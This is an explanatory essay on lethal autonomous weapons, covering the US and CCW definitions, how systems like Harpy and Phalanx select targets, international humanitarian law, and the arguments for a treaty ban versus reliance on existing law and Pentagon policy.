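# Autonomous weapons as combatants: control and accountability in present, imperial and interstellar wars

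## What autonomous weapons are and which rules of war apply

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator intervening. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots". The category is defined by what the weapons do, and existing ones look like missiles, small aircraft and ship guns rather than walking machines with rifles. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the parties agreed to continue the discussions for two more years, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that this fell short of the binding negotiations many governments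 had asked for.

### One attack, three weapons

An attack on an air-defence radar has four steps. The first is detection, in which a person or machine picks the radar's signal or shape out of the background. The second is identification, which means working out what kind of object it is. The third is selection, when the attacker settles on this radar as the target, and the fourth is the attack itself.

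Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it finds a target, goes through all four steps without human help. The crew can launch it into a designated area without intelligence on where any radar is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, without anyone having decided to hit that particular radar. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy aborts the attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes this sequence in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He adds that people had already judged active hostile radars to be lawful targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match had to be.

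A crew flying a remotely piloted drone against the same radar makes those decisions itself. The camera helps with detection, but the crew judges what is on the screen, selects the target and fires.

The Phalanx, a radar-directed rapid-fire gun that warships carry against incoming missiles and aircraft, falls somewhere in between. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden dissertation, quotes the US Navy describing it as capable of "autonomously performing its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". An operator switches on this autonomous mode when more missiles are arriving than a crew can deal with one at a time, and can switch it off again.

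| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew, watching a camera feed | The gun's own radar | The munition's own sensor |
| Identify | Crew | Software, using criteria that people set | Software, using a library that people compiled |
| Select | Crew | Software | Software |
| Attack | Crew fires | Gun fires unless an operator stops it | Munition dives, with nobody approving |
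| Last human decision | To hit this radar | To leave the automatic mode on | To launch into this area |

The library in Harpy's memory is an example of a target profile, the set of sensor readings that an autonomous weapon treats as a target. A profile describes a kind of thing, so the person using the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews.

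Military writers classify the three arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack, as the drone crew does. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can stop it, as on the ship. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves each attack or supervises the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these labels to the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

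Whether US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous depends on when a person chose the target, and the label is a poor guide to what that person knows at the moment of impact. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, described an awkward case to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes that an enemy radar lies ahead and launches a missile at it. Partway there, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar it finds might stand on the roof of a school. US policy still counts the missile as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because the pilot chose a target before firing.

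Decision-support systems are a separate class from autonomous weapons. They propose or rank targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. The best-known American example is the military's Maven Smart System. An autonomous weapon may run similar image-recognition software on similar data, but it selects the target itself. If an analyst receives a list of forty suspected launchers and orders a strike on one, the analyst has selected the target, however little time the choice took.

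### Two definitions

The United States defines autonomous weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also governs how the Pentagon approves them. The directive was first issued in 2012, and its current version dates from January 2023. The definition covers any weapon that, after someone switches it on, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. This includes supervised weapons like the Phalanx, because they can engage targets on their own even though an operator can interrupt them. Weapons that attack only individual targets or specific target groups chosen by an operator are classed as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover mines.

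The international counterpart is paragraph 25 of a report by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting for that conference. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the chair's June draft, which describes weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator taking part in those steps. Delegates kept adjusting the wording until the last days, but those three verbs remained its core.

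Shortly before adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. It does not matter what a manufacturer designed a system for or what its primary function is; the group had considered but not adopted proposals along those lines. So a state could not take a weapon out of the category by describing it as a reconnaissance drone with an attack function, or as a piloted aircraft whose automatic mode is for emergencies.

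He also explained that the paragraph does not cover a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A category of targets from which the system makes its own selection does not qualify. If a commander sends a weapon against the tank column now waiting at a certain bridge, the exception applies. It does not apply if the order is to destroy any tank of a given model found in the valley over the next six hours, because the weapon then selects which tanks to attack.

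The directive draws almost the same line, and some real weapons fall on it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a missile that the US Army designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of vehicles, where each would search for and attack a vehicle on its own. Because people have chosen the concentration, the directive treats this type of weapon as semi-autonomous, and on the chair's explanation, paragraph 25 would seem to exclude it too. That result is somewhat strained because it depends on a crew's choice of formation on a particular day rather than on the hardware's capability. The same submunition could also search an area where nobody has seen anything. The chair answered that delegations should read the two sentences together, which leaves states room to interpret them differently.

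The extra verb, "identify", has also drawn criticism. Harpy's designers did part of the identifying when they compiled its library, so a state could claim that the weapon was not autonomous because a human had performed one of the three functions. Earlier drafts guarded against this with a clause saying that a system can still count as autonomous if the characteristics of its targets were set in advance, and the chair's explanation shows that the clause was kept. Even so, in a Lieber Institute post before the group met, Sari recommended dropping the verb on the ground that identification and selection are long processes that people and machines share.

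The directive binds American forces, whereas paragraph 25 is a working characterisation, and Türkiye stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, nevertheless called the July draft of the paragraph "a workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. A wide definition bans nothing by itself. Delegations pointed out that the decision about which systems to prohibit belongs in a different part of the text, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

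### Old machines and new software

Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and much of what they describe is old. A land mine has a simple target profile, which is enough weight on a plate. It explodes without anyone's approval and cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so some broad definitions of autonomous weapons include mines. Heat-seeking air-to-air missiles were first used in combat in 1958, and CNAS says American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades. According to Horowitz, around 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, most of them using defensive guns like the Phalanx. South Korea and Israel have installed border sentry systems whose sensors can detect approaching soldiers.

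These older weapons work because their targets are easy to recognise. A radar emits radio signals, a jet engine is hot, and an anti-ship missile is small, fast and heading for the ship. An engineer can describe each target with a few thresholds, and another engineer can read them and predict what will trigger the weapon.

A parked truck gives off no such signal. To find one, a weapon has to recognise it from any angle and in any light, and no one has managed to reduce that to a short list of rules. Developers instead use machine learning, training a program on a large set of labelled images until it can sort new ones reliably. Horowitz describes the result to Schneider as a munition that flies to an area, turns on its seeker and checks image after image until it finds a Russian tank. Ukraine has fielded a more limited version, in which a pilot steers a drone towards its target and the onboard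 software finishes the attack if Russian jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Horowitz thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are unsuitable for the job and says that the Pentagon was not using them for it.

Machine learning lets weapons recognize a much wider range of targets, including people and ordinary vehicles, but it does so using a target profile that nobody wrote. A trained classifier can give the same answer to the same image every time and still be hard to predict, because its developers cannot list the features it relies on. Those features are also only a proxy for an object's legal status. In Sari's example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns the appearance of target types before a strike, the software matches visual characteristics, whereas the legal test is whether the object is a military one. The proxy and the legal status usually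 agree. When they don't, a radar-homing weapon fails in ways its makers can mostly foresee, but a classifier may fail in ways its makers cannot.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate.

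Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. An army may destroy the radar that guides the enemy's anti-aircraft missiles, but not a civilian forecasting office's weather radar, even if the two emit similar signals.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An air-defence radar on the roof of an occupied apartment block is still a lawful target, but if the commander expects the strike to kill sixty residents and the enemy has a spare radar an hour away, the attack is very likely unlawful. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so the commander has to weigh them without a formula before the attack. Investigators later judge the decision on what the commander could have known at the time.

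Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off unlawful attacks. For example, a commander with a surveillance drone overhead should use it to look at a building before attacking. If a school bus stops beside the building, the commander should wait.

Autonomy causes the most legal trouble for the duty to verify targets. This duty is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined, although under the Pentagon's own manual attackers should also confirm that the object of attack is the intended target. Sari divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, checking its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that object. Before launch, people can determine that mobile rocket launchers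 are military objectives, but not whether the shape a sensor picks up two hours later is a launcher or a civilian van. A weapon that picks its own targets therefore has to make that last confirmation itself.

According to Sari, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements and cannot delegate them. The attack begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it operates. Sari replies that, taken strictly, this would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not accept. His objection is hard to answer where individual targets are concerned. Still, the ICRC's standard is workable in sufficiently empty surroundings, such as a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping, where a user can know a good deal about anything that might match the target profile. Over a town,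 no user knows enough to meet it. Sari's own alternatives also have drawbacks. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows it down; it can make the judgement itself, which for proportionality is widely agreed to be beyond current systems; or it can break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk, which makes it much less useful.

Both positions agree that IHL places its duties on people and states, not on weapons. Horowitz notes that American law also requires human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous munition. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for new rules, welcomed a line in the draft then before the expert group under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. States must review new weapons for legality and train the forces that use them, and commanders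 and operators must follow the three rules. A machine that performs part of the verification does so on their behalf, and under current law it is their equipment, although there are proposals to treat it as a combatant.

The rules depend on people who have some reason to obey them and can act in time, which imperial and interstellar wars put in doubt. In an imperial war, a state fights to gain or keep rule over a population outside its own political community. The people under attack cannot vote in that state and seldom have standing in its courts, so they have no political power over the commander who sets the weapon's target profile or the government that appointed the commander. In an interstellar war, which is hypothetical, a commander on Earth could not act in time. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, and no signal travels faster than light, so the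 commander would learn that a weapon there had attacked civilians more than four years after it happened, and an order to stop would take just as long to arrive.

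## The case for banning machines that kill people

The strongest argument made by opponents of autonomous weapons is that a machine should not select a person to kill, even when the attack would be lawful. They also expect these weapons to break the rules on distinction and proportionality.

### From a report to a treaty demand

The campaign grew out of *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy group, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone deployed them. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that hold soldiers back from killing civilians, and that the law would be a weaker deterrent because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* (2012), a summary of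 the report, some experts then expected the weapons within 20 to 30 years.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, started in April 2013. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council that called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. In November, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold an experts' meeting in 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014).

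The demand has since become narrower. A ban on every autonomous weapon would cover the Phalanx and take away a ship's defence against missiles. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), another joint report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, instead proposes that states accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Under this disputed standard, people must understand, limit and be able to answer for what a weapon does. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and also those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits on, for example, where and for how long they operate. A navy could probably keep the Phalanx for use against missiles on these terms, but a sentry gun that fires by itself on anyone approaching a border would be illegal.

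The treaty would bind police forces as well as armies. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) also asks states to drop "lethal" from the weapons' official name, because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. Before the CCW's conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked unsuccessfully for a one-year mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

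The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, has wanted a ban for more than a decade. Infobae's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas* (2026) reported that Pope Leo XIV urged states on 30 October 2026 to adopt concrete measures towards one. He also objected to proposals to give AI systems legal personality, which he thought would hide human responsibility from the people those systems harm. A Holy See position paper dated 19 November called for a moratorium and for a prohibition on weapons that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This prohibition goes further than the campaign does, since it would cover a weapon that attacks only trucks if civilians use the same road.

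### The dignity argument

The moral argument for the ban has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may kill a person unless someone who understands the worth of a human life has made a judgement about that person.
2. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, and neither the weapon nor anyone else makes such a judgement about the person it hits.
3. Therefore nobody may use an autonomous weapon to kill people.

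The demand for a judgement comes from the idea of human dignity, which holds that every person has inherent worth and that no one may treat another person as a mere thing. Human Rights Watch infers that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it as well as the result. It quotes Heyns, who wrote in a 2013 report that a human being must decide to use lethal force and "internalize (or assume responsibility for) the cost of each life lost".

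Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argues that machines cannot judge whether to kill because only people know what a life is worth, having experienced loss and being mortal themselves. The Holy See argues that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience and recognising others as people, according to Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. People do make a judgement when they write the target profile or train the software, but they make it months or years before an attack, when nobody's death is imminent, and they are thinking about a kind of person rather than a particular one. A developer who makes "man carrying a rifle" part of a profile has not considered the shepherd who carries one to protect his flock from wolves.

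This argument applies however accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch says that its concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors, which it considers extremely unlikely. Similarly, if a court convicted a man on a statistical score without hearing him, he could complain that nobody had considered his case, even if he was guilty and the score was right more often than juries are. The argument therefore applies to soldiers as well as civilians. An enemy rifleman whom a machine correctly identifies and kills is wronged in a way that he would not be if a sniper shot him.

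Test results cannot refute the dignity argument, but following it could mean that more civilians die. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill five civilians a year and that a machine would wrongly kill two. A state that follows the argument keeps the soldiers, and three more people die each year. Supporters have to accept those deaths to be consistent, because if they reply that nobody has built such a machine, they are relying on error rates.

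Human Rights Watch adds that machines lack the compassion that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully kill. The group concedes that machines would not act out of fear or anger and that soldiers sometimes violate human rights egregiously. Its argument is about outcomes, so it depends on whether soldiers spare more people out of mercy than they kill out of rage. That is an empirical question, and the testimony the group cites from writers on soldiers' reluctance to kill does not settle it.

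The demand for an individual judgement has firmer legal support in policing than in war. Under human rights law, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so an officer has to assess the person in front of her. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly. IHL is more permissive. It generally lets a soldier attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, even when they are asleep in barracks and whatever they have done individually. The dignity argument therefore requires more than the law does in war, as the Holy See openly accepts. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a summary of the Holy See's paper, reports its view that complying with IHL is indispensable but leaves open whether anyone may delegate lethal force in the first place.

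### The Martens clause

Campaigners connect this moral demand to the law through the Martens clause, which is named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference and appears in numerous IHL treaties. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

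Human Rights Watch reads the "principles of humanity" as a duty to respect human life and dignity, which gives the dignity argument a place in the law of war. Supporters of a ban can point to the views of governments, religious bodies and ordinary people as evidence of "public conscience". At least 129 countries had backed a binding treaty by 2025. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups joined an interfaith statement in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). The UN Secretary-General has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", a phrase that Owuamanam's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) also uses. In an Ipsos poll of December 2018, 61 per cent of adults across 26 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons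 would cross a moral line.

This is good evidence of widespread unease, but weaker evidence of a settled public conscience. Almost four in ten respondents did not express opposition, and the poll predates the drone war in Ukraine. A government may also want a treaty because it fears its neighbour's weapons, without thinking them immoral. The clause lists no weapons and gives nobody the authority to decide what public conscience forbids. The Holy See uses it fairly modestly, arguing that some conduct can offend public conscience even though no rule expressly prohibits it. That is a reason to write a rule, but it does not show that the weapons are already illegal. If they were, campaigners would have less need for a treaty.

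### Biased profiles

Even a weapon with a low error rate may make more errors with some groups than with others. A classifier trained on data from wars in which most fighters were men may learn to treat being a man as a sign of being a fighter, and so mistake male civilians for fighters more often than female ones. It may also be less accurate for groups that seldom appear in the data, because it has few examples to learn from. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial AI systems that classified people by gender. Their error rates never exceeded 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two.

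Where the weapons are used may add to the unevenness. Thompson Chengeta, a law professor who worked on the first UN Human Rights Council report on these weapons, expects their users to include many states that already use lethal force disproportionately against communities of colour. He argues that the people at risk in policing and counterterrorism will often be people of colour and Muslim civilians. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in the Global South, warns that automated force will most harm the people least able to build or resist it.

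The gender study shows that companies can sell software that is much less accurate for some groups than for others, but it does not measure how well a weapon would recognise fighters. Developers can narrow such gaps with better data, although an army will find it hard to collect a fair sample of people in territory its enemy controls. Soldiers have biases too, but Human Rights Watch replies that people can learn to check theirs and may have to answer for them.

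The objection matters most as a check on claims about average accuracy. In a hypothetical town with two groups of 10,000 civilians each, soldiers would wrongly shoot 30 people in each group, while a machine would wrongly shoot 5 in one group and 45 in the other. A test on the whole town would show an improvement, because the total falls from 60 to 50, but people in the second group would be 50 percent more likely to be shot by mistake.

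### Artillery, mines and bombing

If every killing must rest on a judgement about the victim, much of ordinary warfare is also wrong. A gun crew shelling a trench 20 kilometres away does not know who is in it, and a bomber crew sees only a building. Neither crew judges its victims individually, yet the campaign to ban autonomous weapons does not ask states to give up artillery.

Supporters could loosen the requirement, which in its strict form rules out artillery. Heyns wrote only that "a human being somewhere" has to take the decision and bear its moral burden. An artillery officer can do that, but so can a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a valley after thinking hard about the people in it, so the looser requirement allows autonomous weapons too.

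Mines are the least difficult case for opponents of autonomous weapons, who generally condemn mines too. The Holy See Mission (2025) told the UN that mines are incompatible with the principles of humanity because anyone can set one off by accident, and that "the same concern" applies to all weapons without meaningful human control. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Convention, although some have recently withdrawn.

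Accepting the same result for artillery and bombing requires a much more radical view of war. Leo XIV goes part of the way. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* he called just war theory, the tradition that sets out when a war can be morally right, "outdated" except for self-defence in the strictest sense, according to Angelus News (2026). The Holy See's paper stays out of the debate, as InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) points out. A pacifist can easily accept the result, but for anyone else it undermines the case for a special treaty. If autonomous weapons are wrong for the same reason as howitzers, a state that relies on howitzers has little reason to give up only the autonomous weapons.

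The other answer is that letting a machine select whom to kill is a separate wrong. A gun crew chooses the place and the time, and the shell follows a path that the crew can calculate. The ICRC, which has proposed its own limits, draws a similar contrast between autonomous weapons and a bullet with a predictable trajectory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. If the shell kills a man in a trench, the officer can say she decided to hit that trench and he was in it. If an autonomous weapon searches a valley and kills one of the two men there, no person decided which man to kill, and the only explanation is a sensor reading.

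This version also fits the campaign's demands better. An autonomous weapon that targets tanks kills crews whom nobody has judged, so the strict premise would forbid it. As long as people kept meaningful control, the campaign would only regulate it, because its target profile describes a vehicle, not a human body.

The delegation answer also has a weakness. A shell kills armed and unarmed people alike, whereas a machine might spare the unarmed, and the people in the valley would surely prefer the machine. Supporters have to explain why selecting victims crudely wrongs them more than not selecting at all. Owuamanam objects that the person who authorises such a weapon never has to see the killing up close, but the same is true of most bomber crews, so distance cannot be the explanation. The insult must lie in the commander's decision to leave the choice of victims to a device when a person could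 have made it, since the device has no attitude towards anyone.

Letting a machine choose whom to kill is plausibly an affront to the victim's dignity, but how serious a wrong it is depends on how much the machine chooses. A commander who releases a weapon over one trench for five minutes leaves it almost nothing to choose, so the case against her is hardly stronger than the case against a gun crew. The dignity argument is strong against a commander who releases the weapon over a province for a month, because she leaves it nearly every choice. A flat ban on targeting people therefore needs other support as well. Supporters can cite the bias of target profiles and the risk of mass killing, and perhaps also that states would find a flat ban easier to police than a limit on how much a weapon may choose.

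## The case for relying on existing law

Governments that oppose a new treaty mostly accept that some uses of autonomous weapons would be wrong. They argue that international humanitarian law already forbids those uses and that an additional ban would lead to more deaths and lost battles.

### Four governments

Russia made this case most plainly in September 2026, the week after the CCW's expert group adopted its report. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the Russian delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions because IHL fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence. The delegate also said that such weapons could reduce harm and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

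Hours before the group adopted the report, the delegate of Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye interprets the report's references to control and human judgement as adding nothing to existing IHL and not requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

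The United States wanted delegations to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and what states should do to comply, and to voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. It did not reject a treaty, and it described the work needed to develop an "instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Israel said less than the others. In its statement on the report, it called the CCW the right forum and stressed that the report prejudges nothing, but gave no view on whether existing law is enough.

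So the four do not all hold the same position. A government that wants to clarify how the law applies has conceded that the law is unclear in places, and Russia did not concede this.

### What the law already forbids

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then teaching military law at the US Naval War College, set out the legal argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon used unlawfully.

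A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects, as with a contagious disease. Most autonomous weapons would pass this test, because their sensors and guidance exist to hit particular things. Whether an attack with them is lawful depends on the circumstances. If a munition can find large vehicles but cannot tell a tank from a bus, a commander may release it over desert where only enemy armour is moving. If she releases it over a town, she violates the rule of distinction, and she cannot excuse herself on the grounds that the machine selected the target.

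A treaty that banned only indiscriminate attacks would therefore repeat existing law, while a broader one would also outlaw the attack in the desert, which endangers no civilian. Existing law also adapts to new technology without amendment. If next year's munition can reliably distinguish tanks from buses, the commander may use it in more places, whereas a ban based on the limits of today's software would stay in force after the software improved.

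The existing rules are broad and contain no numbers, so states can read them differently. Suppose tests show that one in twenty of the vehicles a munition attacks near a road is civilian. One government might approve the weapon after comparing it with unguided artillery, while another might reject it after comparing it with a drone crew watching live video. Both could say in good faith that they respect distinction. Austria warned the September meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Even the term "autonomous weapons" is disputed, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means.

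The expert group's report gives some support to this objection. Brazil complained that the final text failed to recognise obligations that follow from existing IHL, in particular the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That ban is very close to half of Schmitt and Thurnher's test. If every government agreed that the law already contains it, restating it should have been easy. The omission therefore suggests that some governments disagreed, but it doesn't prove this, because some delegations may have disliked the wording rather than the rule.

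Türkiye's reservations are clearer evidence that existing law differs somewhat from state to state. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons, and it put on record that it would conduct such reviews only as its own obligations require. It also declined to accept that the report's "must" clauses reflect customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

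A treaty would not automatically solve this. "Meaningful human control" is at least as open to interpretation as "indiscriminate", and a treaty does not bind states that do not join it. The objection supports more specific rules, for example on how thoroughly to test a weapon before using it near civilians. The American proposal to spell out how IHL applies could produce some of these rules, although states might remain free to ignore them.

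### A machine without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the humanitarian argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that machines, even if imperfect, could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful.

When a car approaches a checkpoint at night without slowing down, a soldier who suspects a bomb has a few seconds to decide whether to fire, and he may die if he waits too long. Many soldiers will fire, and sometimes the driver just hasn't seen the sign. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can have it hold fire until the car reaches the barrier or someone inside starts shooting. It also feels no anger after a bomb kills members of its unit. Arkin proposed adding an "ethical governor", a software component that would check each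 planned attack against rules drawn from IHL and block any attack that broke them.

The argument is good, but part of it has little to do with autonomy. A remotely controlled gun at the same checkpoint is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and its operator, in a bunker, has no reason to fear the car either. An army can therefore get much of the benefit of waiting while a person still makes the decision. Autonomy could also remove the effects of anger and fatigue, and it would keep the gun working if the link to the operator failed.

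The rest of Arkin's argument requires abilities that developers have yet to demonstrate. Holding fire helps only if the machine can recognise a surrender, a wounded fighter or a farmer with a shovel while it waits. The ethical governor is no use if the software feeding it has labelled the shovel a rifle. Autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to people's intentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Testing can show how well current systems recognise people and objects, and Arkin's conclusion depends on the results.

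Someone also has to choose how much restraint the machine shows. An army that cares about civilians could set the checkpoint machine to wait, but if it wanted the road empty, it could set the machine to fire at 200 metres, and the machine would do so without the hesitation a soldier might feel. Arkin's argument therefore shows that autonomous weapons could spare civilians if the army using them wants to.

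### Speed, jamming and numbers

The military argument is clearest at sea, where the Phalanx has an automatic mode because a crew may not have time to approve each shot. Suppose a ship's radar detects anti-ship missiles 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The crew has 80 seconds before they arrive. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check each missile and approve a shot, the ship can deal with four missiles, and a fifth gets through. Against missiles three times as fast, the crew has under 27 seconds, enough to approve one shot.

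An enemy who jams the radio link also defeats every weapon that has to wait for approval. And if each drone needs its own pilot, an army with 500 pilots can fly only 500 drones at a time, however many it builds. An army that requires a person to approve each attack could therefore lose to one that does not.

American planners take the point about speed seriously. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, but it envisions systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that fast wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select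 or strike targets, which is compatible with the doctrine because the doctrine concerns the future. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Military necessity permits only force that serves a legitimate military purpose and that no other rule of IHL forbids, so a commander may not shell a hospital just because that is quicker than going around it. The argument is therefore about which new rules governments should accept, and it is stronger for some weapons than for others. The case based on speed mainly concerns missiles and aircraft, which approach much faster than infantry, and the treaty that campaigners want would allow defences against them. The case based on jamming applies more widely, because a jammer cuts the link whether the drone is chasing a tank or a man.

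### Directive 3000.09

A state that refuses a treaty on these grounds can still restrain itself through national policy. The most developed example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where, how and why to use a weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot, so a munition that searches for radars on its own can meet this standard.

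The testing duties are more concrete. The department must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. If the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. Operators must receive adequate training and controls they can readily understand.

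Senior officials then review the weapon twice, in addition to the normal weapons review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding.

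Many weapons never go through this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode are exempt, including a missile that a pilot fires at a radar he believes is there. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are also exempt if they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

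The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban any type of them. Officials of the department that wants a weapon decide whether it meets the conditions.

### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now called the Department of War by the administration), signed a new AI strategy. The public text does not support Human Rights Watch's statement that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement (Department of War, 2026). The strategy also has a classified annex, so the public text cannot settle the matter completely. But in June the White House ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026), which would have made little sense if he had already scrapped it.

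The January memo did put pressure on the safeguards. It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not in statute, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The directive is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure. The memo does not say that the board may bypass that procedure, though its wording is broad enough that the board might try. Officials must also bring existing AI policy into line with the memo, which treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

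The Pentagon now requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of its dispute with the AI company Anthropic. This applies the existing-law position to suppliers, because a company that accepts the clause cannot hold the military to a stricter standard than the law does. The limits on military use of AI therefore depend more on the law and the directive.

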